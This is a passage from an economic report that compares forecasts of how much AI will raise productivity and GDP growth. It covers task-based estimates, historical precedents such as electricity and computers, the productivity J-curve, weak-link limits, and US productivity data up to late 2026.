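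|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI (log points) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

A fall of 0.45 log points means that the same money buys 57% more output. With a labour share of 0.6, the simple formula for the middle scenario is:

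0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

The exact answer is 2.9%, because tasks are complements in their model. The 3.1% in the table also includes a small gain from faster research.

GDP rises by much more than TFP because automation replaces labour with capital. In the middle scenario, the economy has 13.8% more capital than it would without AI, which accounts for most of the difference between the 3.1% rise in TFP and the 8.3% rise in GDP.

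Korinek and colleagues' model starts from an estimate that, by mid-2026, AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. The tenth is partly a judgement, since about 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 but only for some of their work. With cost falls of 0.30 to 0.45, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026. If that is right, AI had already produced about half of the gain that Acemoglu expects over ten years.

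Faster research contributes little, even in the extreme scenario. In the model, AI does not change research's share of GDP, so if AI raises GDP by 5%, research spending also rises by 5%. That lifts growth from new ideas by at most a twentieth, for example from 1.00% to 1.05% a year. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. The long-run effect of that much extra research would be about 10%, but it takes decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound because new discoveries in their model do not make AI better at automating work.

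They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply a GDP gain of about 8% by 2030, close to the middle scenario. Answers varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time. These public expectations are weak evidence about what will happen.

### The estimates in common units

Other forecasters have used similar inputs. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), the OECD's first estimate, added likely adoption rates and a model of how industries buy from one another. Arnon assumes that generative AI will spread much as computers and the internet did, reaching 40–50% of workers after about a decade. He projects that the boost to TFP growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade.

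*Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), a note from the Canadian bank BMO, cites two more estimates. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth. Researchers at Anthropic based their estimate on how people use Claude. In November 2025 they estimated gains of 1.8 points a year in labour productivity and 1.1 in TFP, and in early 2026 they lowered the labour productivity figure to 1.0–1.2.

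Anthropic's first estimate was high because it was based on large time savings. According to Korinek and colleagues, the conversations with Claude implied about 80% less time per task, a gain of 1.6 log points. Their own starting values, which draw on field trials and leading firms, are roughly a quarter of that gain.

| Estimate | Extra TFP growth (percentage points a year) | Period | Deciding assumption |
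|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Ten years | Firms use AI profitably in only 4.6% of tasks |
| Congressional Budget Office, in BMO | 0.1 | To 2036 | The rate itself is an assumption |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 0.15 | 2025–2035 | 40% of work is exposed, but adoption is slow |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 0.25–0.6 | Ten years | How fast firms adopt AI and how much work it reaches |
| Anthropic, early 2026, in BMO | 0.6–0.7 | As adoption spreads | Time savings in Claude conversations apply across the economy |
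| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 2024–2034 | 60% of tasks are exposed and half of those are profitable |
| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | 0.9 | Ten years of widespread adoption | Firms automate all exposed tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 | Six years to 2030 | The scenario chosen |

The figures for Arnon and Goldman Sachs are their total TFP gains spread evenly over ten years. Those for Korinek and colleagues come from the MIT Stone Center's tool. The Anthropic figure is converted from labour productivity to TFP using the ratio in the company's first estimate.

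Two of the formula's inputs also correspond to two of the three properties of a general-purpose technology, although these economists do not present them that way. The exposed share measures how widely people could use AI. The profitable share measures continuing improvement if the forecaster lets it rise as AI gets cheaper. The match is loose because better models also enlarge the exposed share. These two inputs account for four-fifths of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, so most of their disagreement is about how far AI will spread and how much it will improve.

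The formula has no input for complementary innovation. Korinek and colleagues include new tasks, but in their model these only restore work for people and add no new products. Of the estimates in the table, the Goldman Sachs one allows for such innovation most clearly, with re-employment and new tasks together contributing 2.4 points of the ten-year gain.

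## Estimates that count delay, reorganisation and new inventions

Forecasters can include complementary innovation by basing their estimates on how earlier general-purpose technologies affected growth, rather than on a list of tasks. Aghion and Bunel did this before using Acemoglu's formula, and estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the decade from 2024. That is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points of TFP growth, close to the 0.68 they got from the formula.

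### Electricity and computers as precedents

The two figures come from the rise in labour productivity growth during two earlier waves of technology.

| | Before | During the wave | After | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 |
| Computers, United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 |

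The productivity gains from electricity arrived about thirty years after the technology, because firms first had to rearrange their factories around small motors. That required new wiring and often a new floor plan, and a firm with a working factory had little reason to do this quickly.

Aghion and Bunel apply the thirty-year lag to AI. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules, and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years. Counting from 2012, when a neural network decisively won a major image-recognition contest, would move the gains to 2042, and counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would move them to 2052. The predicted date depends so much on the starting date that the lag is of little use for forecasting.

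The estimated effect depends on which past technology AI is compared with. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) estimate that steam contributed 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.29 points between 1830 and 1860. If Aghion and Bunel had used steam as their precedent, even the later figure would have made their estimate only a quarter to a third as large.

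The method also credits the whole acceleration to one technology, though other causes may have contributed. Europe in the 1920s, for example, was still recovering from the First World War. Aghion and Bunel leave out the years 1914–1920 to reduce this problem. The acceleration can also miss part of what a technology contributes. Bontadini and colleagues cite an estimate that computing and communications equipment and software added 0.67 points a year between 1973 and 1995, before the boom in the table began.

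Aghion and Bunel themselves raise another doubt. Productivity growth from computers may have faded because a few technology companies grew large enough to discourage new competitors. The same companies have dominated the supply of data and computing power for AI from the start.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the delay in a 2021 paper on what they called the productivity J-curve. Firms adopting a general-purpose technology first spend time and money on new processes, training and data. National accounts mostly do not record these as assets, so measured productivity lags while firms build them and rises once they are in use.

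Suppose an insurer's 100 employees settle 100,000 claims a year. For two years, ten of them stop settling claims and redesign the process around AI. The firm now settles 90,000 claims a year with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. If statisticians counted the new process as an investment, as they would a new building, and valued it at the cost of the work put into it, productivity would not have fallen.

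In the third year the ten employees return, and the new process lets everyone settle 15% more claims than at the start. Output rises from 90,000 claims to 115,000. Measured productivity therefore rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement as much as the earlier figures understated it. The firm settled 20,000 fewer claims in total during the change, and the higher output makes up for them in 16 months.

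An IMF (2026) article points out that AI companies, too, often record the costs of training models, refining datasets and creating applications as running expenses instead of investment.

Both sides use the J-curve. Acemoglu says it could make the gain within ten years smaller than his formula implies, because firms may spend much of the decade reorganising. Optimists use it to explain why the early data look weak. The two arguments are compatible, because Acemoglu's is about the total gain by 2034 and the optimists' is about what happens after the dip. But weak data alone cannot support the optimists, since productivity would also look weak if AI were not very useful.

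Better evidence would be that firms are building the unrecorded assets. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which Lichtenberg cites, implies about $280 billion of such spending on AI in 2026, a little under 1% of US GDP. Even if the statistics missed all of it, they would understate the level of productivity by less than 1%. An error that size could hide several years of the gains Acemoglu expects, but not several years of gains of 1.5 points a year.

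### Goldman Sachs's timetable from the personal computer

Elsie Peng, the Goldman Sachs economist who urged patience in July 2026, used data on industries over time to estimate a J-curve for computers. Lichtenberg reports that investment in computing slightly reduced productivity for four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's in 1981, the gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034. In 2024, the bank had expected a measurable effect from 2027.

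These dates are for industries. In the economy as a whole, the computer boom appeared about 15 years after 1981, and the same lag would put an AI boom in 2037.

Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, many applications became valuable only once enough people were connected, and firms had to reorganise. The first two matter less for AI, because the price of a given capability is falling about 13-fold a year and the internet already exists. Bontadini and colleagues similarly argue that AI can reach people as an update to software they already use.

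Reorganisation is harder to speed up. Goldman Sachs estimates that each dollar spent on computer hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working. The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, not necessarily those that bought computers first. AI hardware spending is now growing faster than computer spending did at the same stage, while spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some reorganisation spending, so the comparison is uncertain.

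### AI as an aid to invention

So far the gains come from using AI to produce goods and services. AI could also help people invent, which could keep productivity growing after adoption is complete. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention". Such inventions make research more efficient by improving how people observe, analyse, communicate and organise.

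A technology can be useful across the economy without being a research tool, or the other way round. Electricity spread through the whole economy but was not mainly a research tool. Hybrid corn was useful only to farmers, but it gave breeders a method for producing better varieties for each locality. Bontadini and colleagues class computing and deep learning, the technique behind current AI, as both broadly useful technologies and research tools.

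Their estimate of what this is worth divides the economy in two. One sector produces commercial knowledge, such as software, designs and marketing, and the rest of the economy uses it. AI makes the knowledge sector more productive, and cheaper knowledge then leads other firms to buy more of it. In a simplified form:

extra labour productivity growth = (w + w ÷ L) × d

Here w is the knowledge sector's share of GDP, L is labour's share of income, and d is the extra annual TFP growth that AI brings to the knowledge sector compared with the rest of the economy. The first term in brackets is the direct gain and the second is the gain from wider use. With w at 15%, L at 60% and d at 2.5 points, the United States gets:

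(0.15 + 0.15 ÷ 0.60) × 2.5 = 1.0 points a year

For Europe, Bontadini and colleagues assume a share of 10% and an advantage of 1 point, which gives 0.3.

The size of the knowledge sector explains why their result is so high compared with the history of steam. If the industry that makes a new technology is tiny, the technology adds little at first, however fast it improves. Steam-engine production took about a century to reach 4% of GDP, whereas software is already at about that level in some countries.

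The 2.5-point figure is the weakest input. In American software industries, TFP grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole between 2012 and 2017, and 4.7 points faster between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole 2.6-point difference to generative AI, but ChatGPT was available for only the last two years of the second period. A change in the statistics may also have contributed, because the official data have included a quality-adjusted price index for cloud computing only since 2016. If AI caused half of the speed-up, the American estimate would fall to 0.5 points.

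The estimate also assumes that AI will do for design and marketing what it has done for software. It gives a long-run growth rate but no date by which the economy will reach it. However, the estimate could be too low because it leaves out scientific breakthroughs and the benefits that firms get from one another's ideas.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti give the main reason for doubting that faster invention will quickly lead to faster growth. They estimate that machines in American business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. But every task is essential in their model, so the tasks people still do limit overall growth.

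How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks are perfect complements. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks worth a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Making software, which is 2% of GDP, infinitely productive would then raise output by about 0.9%. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by about 19%. The second result depends heavily on σ, rising to 50% if σ is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75.

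They also simulate growth when AI automates research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, new ideas make further automation possible and growth speeds up, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. Through 2060, this adds an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, leaving incomes 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The economy has not been on that path so far, since the path starts from 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate.

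The historical evidence is less certain than these figures suggest. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their model also leaves out new products that create new tasks. The only complementary innovation it describes in detail is new ways of doing existing tasks.

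Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises them for expecting automation too late, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Both sides accept that growth can explode once machines do every essential task, but they disagree about how long the last of those tasks will take to automate.

### From discovery to economic use

Research also has weak links. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But according to Carollo and colleagues, AI already appears to be speeding up some research and development directly. They cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the protein-structure model AlphaFold and the use of AI coding tools in AI research.

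In 2024, Acemoglu judged that AI was unlikely to have large economic effects through science within ten years. AI can now do original research, so that judgement can no longer rest on AI being unable to do it. The judgement may still be right, because a discovery raises productivity only when somebody uses it to produce something. A proof about the equations of fluid flow, for example, does not by itself make an aircraft cheaper to design or fly. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials. It has identified several million candidates, but researchers must still test them in the laboratory, and manufacturers must then learn to make them at a reasonable cost.

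The delay is shortest when the invention is software. A better algorithm can go into use within days, and if it makes AI models cheaper, every firm that uses them benefits. Acemoglu's judgement is therefore most likely to be proved wrong by advances in AI research and software, and least likely by advances in medicine or materials, where testing takes years. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds little by 2030, but their finding doesn't account for advances in AI research and software.

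Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that research and development was the most promising way for AI to raise GDP. They also expected a delay, partly because firms are moving money into computing capacity that raises GDP only once productivity improves.

### Why fast progress in AI need not bring double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect growth to stay in single digits despite the explosion in AI capabilities. They advise first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate this implies. To become twice as rich in that time, a country must grow by 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

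Standard growth theory allows such rates. Adding machines normally brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to use them, and full automation removes that limit. Moll and Imas argue that several things would have to happen together in practice:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has made cheap, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
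- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition is the weak-link argument applied to household budgets. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people will spend the savings on other things, perhaps nursing care, where output grows slowly. Legal advice then makes up a smaller share of GDP, even if it keeps improving.

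A short burst of growth may not require the last condition, explosive research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% a year with almost no help from research, because automation and investment are enough for a few years. Explosive research matters more for sustaining that growth. Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They consider 4–5% growth more reasonable, which would still be two to three percentage points above the usual rate, a larger increase than Goldman Sachs estimates.

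### The productivity data to late 2026

Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He relied on revised figures showing that the economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, not the 584,000 first reported, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. He read this as the start of the J-curve's upward phase.

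One year of fast growth with little hiring is not enough to establish the cause. 2025 also stands out much less against the average growth of 2.0% that Bontadini and colleagues report for American business between 2017 and 2024. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found only a small aggregate effect from AI and think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

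Bontadini and colleagues read the earlier part of the same pickup as evidence that AI's effect already shows in the statistics. They calculate that software accounted for half of the growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. But they count all software, from payroll systems to chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence of AI's contribution.

The AI boom has also raised GDP through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-centre construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of higher share prices, the estimate was about 0.6%. These figures exclude any gain from using AI. Furman believes such a gain is beginning, but describes the signs as debatable and not large.

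In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economists found no link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of around 30% in two specific uses. Both findings can be true. If those uses made up 3% of the economy and every firm achieved the 30% gain, aggregate productivity would rise by only about 0.9%, and most firms have not achieved that gain.

Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that AI has raised annual TFP growth by about 0.1 points since ChatGPT appeared. An effect that small would be almost impossible to see in the aggregate data, because US productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next.
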